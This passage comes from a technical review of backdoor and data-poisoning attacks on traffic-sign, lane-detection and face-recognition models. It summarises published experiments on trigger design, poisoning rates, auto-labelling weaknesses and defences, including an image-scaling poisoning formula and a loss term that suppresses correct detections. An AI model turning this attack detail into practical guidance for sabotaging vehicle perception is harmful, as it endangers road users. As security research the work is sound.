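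Such an attacker would also get varied images without simulating them. Cars pass a sign at different speeds, in different lanes and at different times of day, and the sticker's width in the image triples as a car approaches from 30 m to 10 m. *BadDreamer* (2026), which plants a backdoor in models that generate driving video, has to create this variety artificially by adjusting the brightness and reflections of its trigger, a delivery rider in yellow, to suit sunny, cloudy, rainy and night scenes. Removing near-duplicates would make the remaining images more varied still.

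An attacker who varies the poisoned examples probably needs more of them, though. Of the three attacks that Li and colleagues strengthened with random changes, the one with the fewest poisoned images had the weakest results, and its basic success rate on one network fell from 96% to 86%. The attacker in these experiments also had either labels that suited the attack or direct control over training, and variety does not help an attacker who lacks such labels.

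### Commercial cars remember signs

A trigger that works in a single frame may still fail to change what the car does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested evasion attacks on four recent car models from leading brands in the US, using stickers that earlier researchers had designed to hide a sign. Because the cars' software is secret, they developed the stickers on public models and hoped the effect would carry over.

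The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. Of 30 combinations of sign, sticker, public model and car, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. These rates don't estimate how often a backdoor would work, because a backdoored model has learned the trigger itself, so the attack doesn't depend on a weakness shared by two different models.

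One of the team's explanations, that cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears, does apply to backdoors. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as being there. Object-tracking software normally drops an object from memory within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location.

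With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it, while one who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. Suppose there are ten independent moments. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each would keep it hidden throughout only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), while a false sign that works just 10% of the time at each would fool the car 65% of the time. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so the real gap may be smaller. But when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the model.

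A small sticker on a stop sign is at a particular disadvantage against a car with this kind of memory. At 30 m, the sign is 42 pixels wide and may already be readable, while the sticker is only 5.5 pixels wide. The car could register the stop sign before the sticker is large enough to activate the backdoor, then remember the sign for the rest of the approach.

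## Whether labelling gives the attacker the label it needs

Suppose fleet cars record a thousand clear pictures of stop signs with stickers on them, and the developer keeps them all. Each picture still needs a label, and an honest annotator will almost always write "stop sign", because a small sticker doesn't make the sign hard to recognise. These labels teach the model to ignore the sticker, and an environment-only attacker has no direct way to change them.

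### Correct labels remove backdoors

Defenders use the same effect on purpose. For each answer a model can give, Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, finds the smallest pattern that pushes any image towards that answer. If one of these patterns is abnormally small, it is probably a rough copy of an attacker's trigger. The defender then removes the backdoor by unlearning, which *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes as stamping the copied pattern on spare images and retraining the model on those images with their true labels.

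In the original experiments, the backdoor in one traffic-sign recognition model had an attack success rate of 97.4%. The researchers took a tenth of the training images, put the copied pattern on a fifth of those while keeping the correct labels, and trained the model on this sample once. The attack success rate fell to 0.14%. Retraining with the attacker's real trigger instead of the copy reduced it to 0.19%. Retraining on normal images alone left it at 95.7%, so the drop came from the correctly labelled trigger images, which made up only about 2% of the training set. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.5% to 92.9%, but retraining without any trigger lowered it slightly more.

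Later defences kept this step. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes methods that reconstruct a trigger and then retrain the model to unlearn it, and *Narcissus* (2022) describes a newer one that alternates between the two for several rounds. These methods can fail when the reconstruction is poor. A fleet doesn't have that problem, because its cameras film the real sticker. An honest labelling team therefore does much the same work as these defences, without knowing about any attack.

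### How many labels would have to be wrong

Labelling teams do make mistakes, so suppose that 20 of the 1,000 stickered stop signs end up labelled "speed limit". The usual loss for one image is −log of the probability that the model gives to its label. If the 1,000 pictures look alike to the model, it will give all of them roughly the same probability p of being a speed limit sign, and the total loss is

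L(p) = −20 log p − 980 log(1 − p)

A model that fits its data well gives each answer a probability that roughly matches its share of the labels on similar images. If 20 of 1,000 images of stickered stop signs are mislabelled "speed limit", the training loss is smallest when the model gives "speed limit" a probability of 20/1,000, or 2%. The model would then be about 98% sure that a stickered stop sign is a stop sign. For "speed limit" to become the more likely answer, more than 500 of the 1,000 labels would have to be wrong. If the mistakes are spread over several wrong answers, "stop sign" can remain the most likely answer even with fewer than half of the labels.

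This argument is based on the loss function, not on measurement, and it has several limits. What matters is which pictures the network treats as similar, and it may find a smaller group within the thousand. If all 20 mistakes came from 30 pictures taken at dusk, two thirds of that group would have the wrong label, and the model might learn a backdoor that works only at dusk. A network that can memorise its training set will also learn the wrong label of a single mislabelled image, as Carlini (2021) points out in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*. But memorising 20 photographs would not necessarily make the model misread the same sticker on a different sign.

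Training methods that put extra weight on examples the model gets wrong can also change the result. If each of the 20 mislabelled pictures counted 50 times, together they would outweigh the 980 correctly labelled ones, by 1,000 to 980.

The car's behaviour can also depend on how confident the model is, not just on its most likely answer. A detector typically reports an object only if its score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a stickered sign that is unlabelled in 40% of the pictures might score about 0.6 and go unreported, even though it is labelled correctly in the other 60%. A cautious car might instead brake at a 30% chance of a stop sign, and the attacker would then need more than 70% of the labels to be wrong.

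The clearest exception is *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), in which Jha, Hayase and Oh changed 1,000 of the labels in CIFAR-10 (2%) and none of the training images. The resulting model gave the attacker's answer on 99.4% of test images with the trigger, although no training image contained it. However, the researchers used an elaborate optimisation to choose which labels to change. A dishonest annotator might be able to do that, but random mistakes by honest annotators would not have the same effect.

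### How fleets label their recordings

Much of this labelling is now auto-labelling, in which models label the recordings and people check only part of the results. These models can be larger and slower than those in the car. *MotionSync* (2026) explains that they can also use the whole drive, while a car has only the frames it has already recorded.

Most such systems for 3D objects follow what *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026) calls detect, track and refine. A detector finds objects in each frame, a tracker links the detections of the same object, and a third step uses the whole track to correct each box. One of these systems was more accurate than human annotators on data from Waymo, the driverless taxi company. In *MotionSync*'s own tests, people labelled a quarter of the data and the system labelled the rest. A detector trained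 on this mixture was 96.9% as accurate as when it was trained only on human labels.

A Tesla patent by Bauch, Elluswamy and colleagues (2021), *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*, describes how later frames can supply the label for an earlier one. A car might record 30 seconds of video while driving along a lane. The distant part of the lane line is hard to locate in the first frame, so the software ignores detections below a certainty threshold and uses later frames, recorded when the car is closer. It then combines the reliable pieces into one 3D line and attaches that line to the first frame as its label. The patent also lists traffic signs among the things this method could label. *SparseLaneSTP* (2026) uses a similar method, collecting high-confidence, close-range detections of lane lines along the car's path.

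Copying labels from close frames to distant ones makes some mistakes much less likely. If a sticker confuses the labelling model only at a distance, the labels from closer frames will correct the mistake. But the sticker is largest at close range, and if it fools the model there, the same method will copy the wrong label to distant frames in which the sticker is barely visible. Those distant frames would be less dangerous than the close ones, because they look like pictures of ordinary stop signs, and the many correctly labelled pictures of ordinary stop signs would outweigh them.

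Combining several drives past the same sign also has a mixed effect, because it reduces occasional errors but reinforces an error that occurs on most drives. Suppose the labelling model misreads a stickered sign on 30% of drives, independently each time, and the developer takes a majority vote over nine drives. The vote is wrong about 10% of the time. If the model misreads the sign on 60% of drives, the vote is wrong 73% of the time. In reality the errors would not be independent, because every car films the same sticker.

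Developers can check camera-based labels against other data. The map data in Tesla's patent includes speed limits, so a developer could compare a "speed limit" label with the limit on the map. Laser sensors show that a flat object stands at the roadside, but they usually reveal little about what is printed on it. *VESPA* (2025), on automatic labelling of laser data, has to use another source to identify each object. Laser data would therefore be more useful for noticing a missing sign than for correcting a misread one.

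### An object that fools the labelling model

The most direct way to get a wrong label is to place an object that the labelling model misreads. This is an evasion attack on the labelling model, and the mislabelled recordings then become dirty-label poisoning for the next driving model. Gupta and Passerone list inputs designed to fool a model among the ways to poison a vehicle's training data, but no published experiment appears to have tested this on the auto-labelling of driving data.

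The closest test is in malware detection, where developers often take their training labels from antivirus programs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that small changes to a file could reverse the antivirus verdict while leaving the file almost unchanged in the features the detector uses. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets and made altered versions that all 13 antivirus engines in the test misclassified. Eight detectors trained on data that included these mislabelled versions then misclassified an average of 92% of the original targets, although the poisoned files for each target made up only 0.06% of the training data.

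The result shows that fooling automatic labellers can poison a model trained on their labels, even when 13 labellers have to agree. But the attackers could test their files on the antivirus engines as often as they liked and see each verdict, whereas someone who puts a sticker on a sign never sees the label. The attack also had a different aim, since it made detectors misjudge particular files instead of planting a trigger that works on any file.

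Plenty of evidence shows that objects can fool the types of model that do the labelling. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches made detectors miss objects or lowered their confidence in digitally edited images. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a vision-language model steered two small vehicles around a purpose-built track. The vehicles completed 72% of their runs without patches and 11% after the researchers put up printed patches. That model gave driving commands rather than labels, but developers also use vision-language models for labelling. Xiaomi's *DriveFoundry* (2026), for example, uses one to help annotate difficult driving scenes, and experts then correct the annotations.

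Several things make the attack harder against a real fleet. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that pedestrians fill a much smaller part of high-resolution driving images than of the usual test pictures, which makes it harder for a patch to stay effective. The attacker also has to design the object without access to the labelling model, and most of the stickers tested on commercial cars, which were designed under the same limitation, failed. Some developers also combine several detectors. *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026) labels data by merging the output of detectors trained on different datasets and then refining the boxes over time. To corrupt these labels, the object would have to fool most of the detectors from close up in enough frames.

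It is probably easier for an attacker to get a sign left unlabelled than to get it labelled as a particular wrong class. Detector training treats any part of the image without a box as background, so a missing box trains the model not to detect the sign. A person who checks only the existing boxes will not notice the omission. The tracking step provides some protection because it can fill the gap if the labelling model found the sign in other frames.

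A human audit is most useful against the kind of error the attacker needs. People who check a random 5% of the 1,000 stickered signs would see about 50. If 20 of the 1,000 labels were wrong, they would find one mistake on average, which would look like ordinary carelessness. If just over 500 were wrong, they would find about 25, nearly all on signs with the same sticker. But the stickered signs would be scattered among many other images, so a team that corrects each label without comparing them could still miss the pattern.

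An attacker who could make an object that fools the labelling model might not need to poison the training data. The labelling model uses more frames and often more computing power than the model in the car, so an object that fools it may well fool the car immediately. Poisoning could make the weakness last through the next round of training, but the attacker could no longer freely choose an inconspicuous trigger.

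### Models that label their own training data

A pseudo-label is a model's own guess, used as if it were a correct label. Semi-supervised learning combines a small set of human labels with a large set of pseudo-labels. In FixMatch, a common method, the model looks at a mildly altered copy of an unlabelled image u, such as a flipped one, and gives its best answer ŷ. If its confidence is above a threshold, it then trains on a heavily altered copy of the same image with ŷ as the label:

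loss(u) = ℓ(θ, strong(u), ŷ) if confidence > τ, otherwise 0

Here strong(u) is the heavily altered copy and τ is the threshold, for example 0.95. Since nobody reviews ŷ, training on a confident mistake can make the model more likely to repeat it.

Carlini used this to make a model misclassify one chosen image, by adding a chain of unlabelled images that gradually blended from a labelled picture of the wrong class into the chosen one. If Carlini had added only the chosen image, the model would have given it the correct pseudo-label. With the chain, the model learned the labelled picture, became confident that the most similar blend belonged to the same class, and then labelled each successive blend the same way until it reached the chosen image. Across three datasets and three training methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when the added images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data,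 and 91% when they made up 0.5%.

These attacks used digitally blended pictures, and each affected only one image, so they did not plant a backdoor. The attacker also had to know one of the labelled examples. Otherwise, only about half the attacks succeeded, even at 1%. More human labels made the attacks less successful against some methods. Raising the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut successes against MixMatch from five out of eight to one, but successes against FixMatch stayed at seven out of eight. It is hard to see how someone at the roadside could produce the chain, which would need a series of signs partway between a stop sign and a speed limit sign.

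Two other studies did plant backdoors through unlabelled images, and their results support the honest-label problem. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, first tried an existing attack that alters images of other classes so that the model will give them the target label. When the attacker had no access to the human-labelled data, the attack succeeded about 1% of the time. The training method altered the images so heavily that it disrupted the attacker's changes, and the model didn't give the images the target label. The researchers concluded that poisoned images should come from the target class, where the correct pseudo-label is also the one the attacker wants. Using a faint pattern across the whole image, this approach usually succeeded more than 80% of the time with 0.2% of the training data poisoned.

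Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, also poisoned pictures from the target class. They put a pattern in all four corners of 500 pictures, 1% of the dataset, and distorted the pictures to make the pseudo-labels less predictable. Their best average success rate was 96.9%. The sticker plan's equivalent would be to put stickers on speed limit signs and not on stop signs. Both studies edited image files. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a small pattern worked at most about 10% of the time, partly because the training method often cropped or covered it.

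A fleet that repeatedly retrains its labelling model creates a slower feedback loop. The label-share arithmetic suggests that, unless a person intervenes, labelling errors on stickered signs tend to disappear if they start as a minority of the labels and spread if they start as a majority. If 2% of the labels are wrong, the next model labels nearly all the signs correctly, so the following round contains fewer errors. If 60% are wrong, the next model's most likely output is wrong for almost all the signs, and the following round's labels can be close to 100% wrong. In *DriveFoundry*, experts intervene by correcting the annotations behind verified failures. The corrected versions replace the old ones in later training, and the annotation system itself learns from the corrections.

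A labelling model that already has a backdoor doesn't necessarily pass it on, either. Jha and colleagues had a backdoored model label clean images and trained a second model on the result. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on the first model and 0.2% on the second, presumably because none of the images contained the trigger that sets off the wrong labels. A fleet that keeps filming the sticker would not have this protection. The researchers could also implant a backdoor using clean images by designing the labels for that purpose, and *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) mentions a related attack that poisons the models used to caption images. Both require much more access than an environment-only attacker has.

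Developers already expect pseudo-labels to be noisy. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) trains driving detectors on labels from vision-language models, using a method designed to limit the effect of wrong labels. It reports that adding even a few human labels improves the results substantially. Such methods are likely to remove scattered mistakes better than consistent ones, which can look like real features of the data.

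### Ambiguous labelling rules

Annotators follow written rules, which may not cover every object. Someone has to decide whether a stop sign printed on the side of a van counts as a stop sign, or whether to label a real one that is mostly covered. If annotators are told to skip mostly covered signs, every careful annotator will leave them unlabelled, which is one of the few ways a majority could get the label wrong while following the rules.

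There seem to be no published measurements of how often this happens. It would not help an attacker who uses a small sticker, because the sign stays easy to recognise. Something that covers most of a sign is conspicuous, and it hides the sign from the car even without poisoning. Developers can also label a hidden object as hidden instead of leaving it out. *SparseLaneSTP*, for instance, marks which points on a lane line are hidden. Tesla's effort to collect examples of stop signs behind leaves suggests that a developer will work hard to label such cases properly once it notices them.

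### Labels from what happened next

Some labels come from events and need no annotator. Tesla's patent gives the example of predicting whether a neighbouring car will change lanes. The software uses the whole clip to determine whether the car moved over, then attaches the outcome to an early frame, so that the model learns to predict lane changes. It is difficult to make such a system record the wrong outcome, but people in the scene can influence the outcome itself. Another driver can choose when to change lanes, and the label will correctly record that choice. An attacker could therefore affect these labels without causing any labelling error, but would have to make an object and an event occur together repeatedly, as in the correlation attacks discussed later.

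When the label is the driver's own behaviour, the driver labels the data, as an honest annotator would. Most people stop at a stop sign with a sticker on it, so the recording pairs the sticker with the correct action, braking.

*PhysWAM* (2026) trains a driving model on 103,281 short pieces of recorded driving without new human labels. The correct answers come from the recordings: the next four seconds of video and movement, laser measurements, maps and existing boxes around objects. If a labelling model drew some of those boxes wrongly, the errors would carry over into the training data. The video part uses no labels, so if the model has to predict the next frames as a car approaches a stop sign with stickers on it, the correct answer is a larger image of the same stickered sign.

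## Experiments on traffic signs and lane markings

In the best-known experiments with stickers on stop signs, the researchers wrote the wrong labels themselves, so they did not have to overcome honest labels. They also added the stickers to the training pictures digitally. They used real stickers and cones only later, to test models that already had a backdoor.

### The stop sign and the Post-it note

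Gu and colleagues used a public set of 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, with a box and a label for each sign. They grouped the signs into stop, speed limit and warning signs. Their detector, Faster R-CNN, has three parts. The first turns the picture into a map of visual features, the second proposes boxes that might contain a sign, and the third classifies the sign, if any, in each box.

BadNets tested three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. The researchers used the existing bounding boxes to position and scale the trigger, but the boxes did not give the angle needed to tilt it to match the sign. For each trigger, they trained one model on stop signs that had the trigger and were relabelled as speed limit signs, and another on signs that had the trigger and random wrong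 labels. They did not report how many sign pictures they poisoned, and the paper's 10% figure comes from a separate test on handwritten digits.

These are the results for the models that learned to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs:

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
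| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that such models would pass a buyer's accuracy test. That seems right for average accuracy, at least with the square and flower triggers. But accuracy on speed limit signs fell by between 4 and 12 percentage points, so a developer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

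The models trained on random wrong labels were even less reliable when the trigger was present. With the yellow square as the trigger, the model read only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. The square also lowered the accuracy of a model trained on clean data from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the sticker itself causes a few of the errors.

For the physical test, the researchers stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph, which the model classified as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. They made sure no cars were around and removed the note afterwards. One photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate, and they did not test the note from a moving car.

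They also tested whether the backdoor would survive if a buyer adapted the US model to another country. They retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. In a model that never had the backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor therefore partly survived, but it was much weaker. The researchers could strengthen it by amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger, but this requires direct access to the model.

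### When the detector reports both signs

A detector can draw two boxes around one object and give them different labels. Researchers usually count an attack on a detector as successful if the attacker's label appears, even if the correct label also appears. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retested several earlier attacks and also measured how often the detector still reported the correct sign.

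They trained detectors on street photographs with small blue squares added digitally to the signs, then tested them on photographs of real signs with real blue squares. The test photographs came from Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024). *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World*, their paper, had shown that backdoors trained on digital triggers often work less well on physical ones. Doan and colleagues also published videos in which a detector classifies real give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs when the trigger is on them.

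One of the retested attacks, BadDet, relabels signs with the trigger much as Gu and colleagues did. It had these results on the real signs, with the square in a fixed position:

| Detector | Attacker's sign reported | Correct sign still reported |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 94% | 99% |
| FCOS | 80% | 81% |
| DINO | 80% | 22% |
| YOLOv5 | 82% | 22% |

With Faster R-CNN, the backdoor nearly always added a false sign and almost never removed the real one. A car that detects both a stop sign and a speed limit sign might well stop. Gu and colleagues used the same type of detector but did not measure whether it still detected the real sign, so their success rates of over 90% may overstate the danger at a junction.

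The retest also covered attacks that try to make the detector miss signs. In the simplest one, the attacker goes through the training data and deletes the boxes around signs that carry the trigger. On real signs this worked 70% of the time with DINO, 36% with YOLOv5, 15% with FCOS and 0.5% with Faster R-CNN. A missing box is probably the easiest labelling error for an environment-only attacker to cause, but on these figures it often wouldn't be enough to create a backdoor.

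Even when Dunnett and colleagues poisoned every suitable image, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still sometimes reported both signs. In the disappearance attacks, higher poisoning rates mostly lowered the detector's normal accuracy.

Their own attack also changes the training software. It adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector remains confident about the correct class of a sign with the trigger:

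penalty = −log(1 − σ(z − τ))

Here z is the detector's score for the correct class, τ is a limit the attacker chooses, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.7 when z equals τ and about 5 when z is 5 higher, so training pushes the score down. With half the training images poisoned, Faster R-CNN output the attacker's sign for 90% of the real signs and still output the correct one for 27%. But on YOLOv5, the new attack did worse than plain relabelling. An attacker who can only edit the dataset or place objects at the roadside cannot add this penalty.

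### Two traffic cones beside a lane

A lane detector outputs lines rather than object labels, so an attacker has to train it on wrong lines. Han and colleagues tried two ways of doing this with their pair of traffic cones. They used four lane detection models that work in different ways and TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 road images for training.

In one variant, they added the cones to between 20 and 100 images (0.6% to 2.8% of the set) and redrew a lane boundary so that it bent in the wrong direction. This variant requires the attacker to control both the images and the annotations.

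Han and colleagues measured the result as the angle between two lines from the car's position, one to the middle of the lane's true far end and one to the far end that the model predicted. They appear to have measured this angle in the image rather than on the road, so it does not translate directly into steering.

With 20 poisoned images, the cones turned the predicted direction by an average of 16° to 25°, depending on the model. With 100 images, they turned it by 21° to 25°. Models trained without poisoned images were off by 1° to 3° on the same pictures. When there were no cones, the poisoned models were about as accurate as the unpoisoned ones. Each test used 50 clean pictures and 50 with cones.

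The other variant leaves the annotations alone. It exploits the fact that training software shrinks images before the model sees them. Suppose the annotator receives a picture of a road that bends right, with no cones in it, and correctly marks the lanes. The attacker has changed individual pixels so that the shrunk picture shows a different road, one that bends left and has the two cones beside it. The annotation still describes a bend to the right. To find such a picture s, the attacker minimises

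‖s − s₀‖ + ‖scale(s) − s₁‖

where s₀ is the innocent picture, s₁ is the small picture with the cones, and "scale" is the shrinking step. The first term keeps the change hard to see, and the second makes the shrunk version match the attacker's picture. This attacker doesn't need to control the annotations, but must be able to edit every pixel of the training images before annotation. They also need to know which shrinking method the developer uses, or prepare a version for each common one.

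The attack apparently used about 100 poisoned images for each direction of bend, and it threw the predicted direction off by 21° to 35°. Han and colleagues call this a "clean-annotation" attack, but the annotation is correct only for the full-size image that people see, not for the shrunk one the model trains on, so the attack is closer to dirty-label poisoning. Anyone who inspected the shrunk images could see the mismatch. Real cones on a road could not produce it, because they would appear in both images.

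After the tests on TuSimple, Han and colleagues tested the poisoned models in a car park and on a road rather than in a driving simulator. They used a small unmanned vehicle and a test vehicle that runs Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one run, the unmanned vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and drove into the trees at the roadside. They documented the vehicle tests with pictures and videos but did not report how many runs succeeded or failed.

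The attack's success rate on recorded images is also unclear. Han and colleagues give a rate of about 96% in their introduction, but they report their main results as angles, and in an appendix they describe the conventional success rates as very low. They explain that the conventional measure counts all the lane lines in a picture, while their attack moves only the lines of the car's own lane. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the mud trigger, object that a large angle shows only that the model is wrong, not that it is wrong in the way the attacker wanted.

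Their lane-shifting test gave about 53% even to a BadNets patch that had no apparent effect. The patch averaged only 9% on the same model in another test, which aimed to make all the lane lines disappear. The mud trigger averaged between 91% and 97% on the four lane models across changes in viewpoint, weather and light, compared with 34% to 47% for the cones. These figures probably show the difference between the two triggers better.

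### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

A sticker or cone is visible as soon as it is placed, and a road crew may remove it before the target car arrives. To avoid this, *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sign trigger made of transparent fluorescent ink, which glows green under ultraviolet light. The sign looks normal until someone points an ultraviolet lamp at it.

The attacker supplies a poisoned dataset and knows nothing about the developer's model. To make the poisoned images, the researchers photographed the glowing ink and used its colours to fill random four-sided shapes on a computer, each covering about 5% of the picture. They laid these shapes faintly over 5% of the training images and changed those images' labels to the attacker's target class. Because the shape varied between images, the model could not depend on one exact outline.

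The researchers first tested the attack with digitally drawn ink on German, Belgian and Chinese sign datasets, using four image classifiers, and compared it with six digital attacks. Its average success rate was about 97% on each dataset, while that of BadNets ranged from 71% to 91%. Two attacks that spread a faint pattern over the whole image did slightly better than the new attack on the Belgian signs. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed close to that of models trained on unpoisoned data.

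Fewer or smaller triggers had very different effects on the three datasets. With 1% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on the German signs, 73% on the Chinese signs and only 9% on the Belgian signs. Wu and colleagues link the low Belgian figure to that dataset's small size, since 1% of it is far fewer images. Shrinking the glowing area to 1% of the image also cut success on the Belgian signs to about 6%.

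The comparison with seven physical attacks is limited because Wu and colleagues compared only features, such as whether people can see the attacks in advance, and did not measure success rates on the same signs. The seven attacks use a bomb sticker, traffic cones, reflective tape, mud, printed patches, a laser beam and infrared light. Four of them are evasion attacks, not backdoors.

In their own physical test, the researchers put a painted sign on a tripod on a closed road. By day, the attack worked in 90% to 100% of tries at 1 and 2 m, but the glow was no longer clearly visible at 3 and 4 m. At night, it worked in at least 90% of tries up to 3 m and in 50% to 100% at 4 m, depending on the angle. All the rates are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten tries per condition. They attribute the drop to the lamp's spreading beam, so the glow might still be visible to a more distant camera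 if someone lit the sign from close up.

*FIGhost* gives some support for this. Its attacker uses a red glowing heart that resembles graffiti, controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model. The researchers took 104 photographs of real signs with a lamp and a phone camera, both 5 m away, and the attack worked on 94% to 100% of the photographs. When they varied the camera's distance, the success rate fell sharply only beyond 20 m.

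That study also included two vision-language models, which describe a sign and recommend an action in words. Their training examples have written answers instead of labels, so the researchers used another language model to rewrite the answers. When the heart was glowing, the poisoned models could report that there was no sign, report a stop sign on a blank board, or advise stopping at a speed limit sign.

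Wu and colleagues tried seven defences on one of their poisoned classifiers. Neural Cleanse did not flag it as poisoned. Retraining on clean images left the attack's success rate above 85%, and two other repair methods left it at 89% or more. The remaining three methods worked on only some datasets. FT-SAM, a more elaborate form of retraining, cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5% on the German signs, but only from 95% to 94% on the Belgian signs. I-BAU, another retraining method, showed a similar pattern. Pruning, which removes neurons from the network, worked on the Belgian and Chinese signs but not on the German ones.

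The ink's invisibility would hinder an environment-only attacker, because a fleet car would record a normal sign in ordinary light and the trigger would never reach the training data. Someone would have to light the sign each time a fleet car came past, and an annotator who noticed the glow would presumably still label the sign correctly. Attackers who can edit the dataset avoid both problems because they draw the glow into the images and choose the labels.

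### Who supplied the triggers and the labels

| Study | Who added the trigger to the training data, and how | Who set the labels | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate or other result | Physical part of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Researchers, by pasting stickers onto pictures of signs | Researchers | Not reported for signs | 90–94% | One photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it note |
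| Han and colleagues, changed annotations | Researchers, by inserting cones into pictures | Researchers | 0.6–2.8% | Direction off by 16–26° | Two vehicles, no success rate |
| Han and colleagues, original annotations | Researchers, by hiding a second picture in the pixels | Original annotators, but wrong after shrinking | About 3% | Direction off by 21–35° | Two vehicles, no success rate |
| Zhang and colleagues, mud trigger | Researchers, by adding brown pixels | Researchers | 10% | 83–95% on average when shifting lanes | Small robot car indoors, 75–95% |
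| Wu and colleagues | Researchers, by drawing the glow on pictures | Researchers | 5% | 95–100% | Real sign at 1–4 m, 50–100% where the glow was visible |
| *FIGhost* | Researchers, by pasting in images of real glowing ink | Researchers | Varied | 94–100%, on real photographs | 104 photographs of real signs at 5 m |
| Dunnett and colleagues, own attack | Researchers, by adding blue squares to pictures | Researchers, who also changed the training loss | 50% | 92–98% when changing the sign's class | Photographs of real signs, 68–90% |

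None of these researchers left a real object where a fleet would record it and then waited for someone else to label the recording.

For an environment-only attacker, the success rates therefore apply only to the last step, setting off a backdoor already in the model. If such an attacker had a 1% chance of getting a backdoor into the model, the whole plan would succeed less than 1% of the time, even if the real sticker then worked 95% of the time. The experiments give good reason to believe the sticker's success rate can be high at short range, but they don't estimate the chance of getting the backdoor into the model.

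Training on recordings of the real sticker could narrow the gap that Doan and colleagues found between digital and physical triggers. But those recordings would not come with the wrong label that the attack needs. In Dunnett and colleagues' retest, the detector often still detected the real sign even when attackers chose every wrong label.

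## Experiments on face recognition

None of the road experiments above trained a model on photographs of the real sticker or cone. Face recognition researchers have trained models on photographs of real triggers more than once, because photographing a volunteer in sunglasses is much easier than putting stickers on road signs. Their experiments give the most careful measurements so far of how well a backdoor works when the camera records the trigger itself, as it would for an environment-only attacker.

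A face recognition model labels each photograph with the name of one of the people it was trained to recognize. The attacker wants the model to label anyone who wears the trigger as one particular person, such as an employee whose face opens a locked door.

### Glasses edited into photographs, then worn

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, considered a dishonest member of the team that collects the training data. This attacker knows nothing about the model or the rest of the dataset, and can only add a few photographs labeled with the wrong name. The dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos.

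The researchers first edited pictures of glasses onto other people's faces. To make the glasses hard to notice, they blended them in faintly:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

where x is the original photograph, k is the picture of the glasses and α is how solid the glasses look. They applied this only to the pixels that the glasses cover, with α at 0.2 in training and 1 in testing. With 57 poisoned photographs, about 0.01% of the dataset, medium or large purple sunglasses had an attack success rate above 90%. Large black-framed glasses managed only 7% with the same number, probably because thin frames change much less of the face.

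Real glasses gave mixed results. The researchers photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs, sunglasses and reading glasses. To make the attack work on these photographs, they had to add both edited pictures and real photographs of people in the glasses to the training set, all labeled with the wrong name. They tested each friend on a model whose training set included the other four wearing the glasses, but not that friend.

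With sunglasses, the attack worked on every photograph for two of the five people after 40 poisoned examples, but still failed on some photographs of the other three after 200. Reading glasses were less reliable, although the attack worked on at least one of each person's five photographs after 80 examples. Each success rate comes from only five photographs, so one photograph changes it by 20 percentage points.

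### Seven objects and ten volunteers

Wenger and colleagues ran a much larger test. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, against different backgrounds. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 photographs and one of seven cheap trigger objects in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings.

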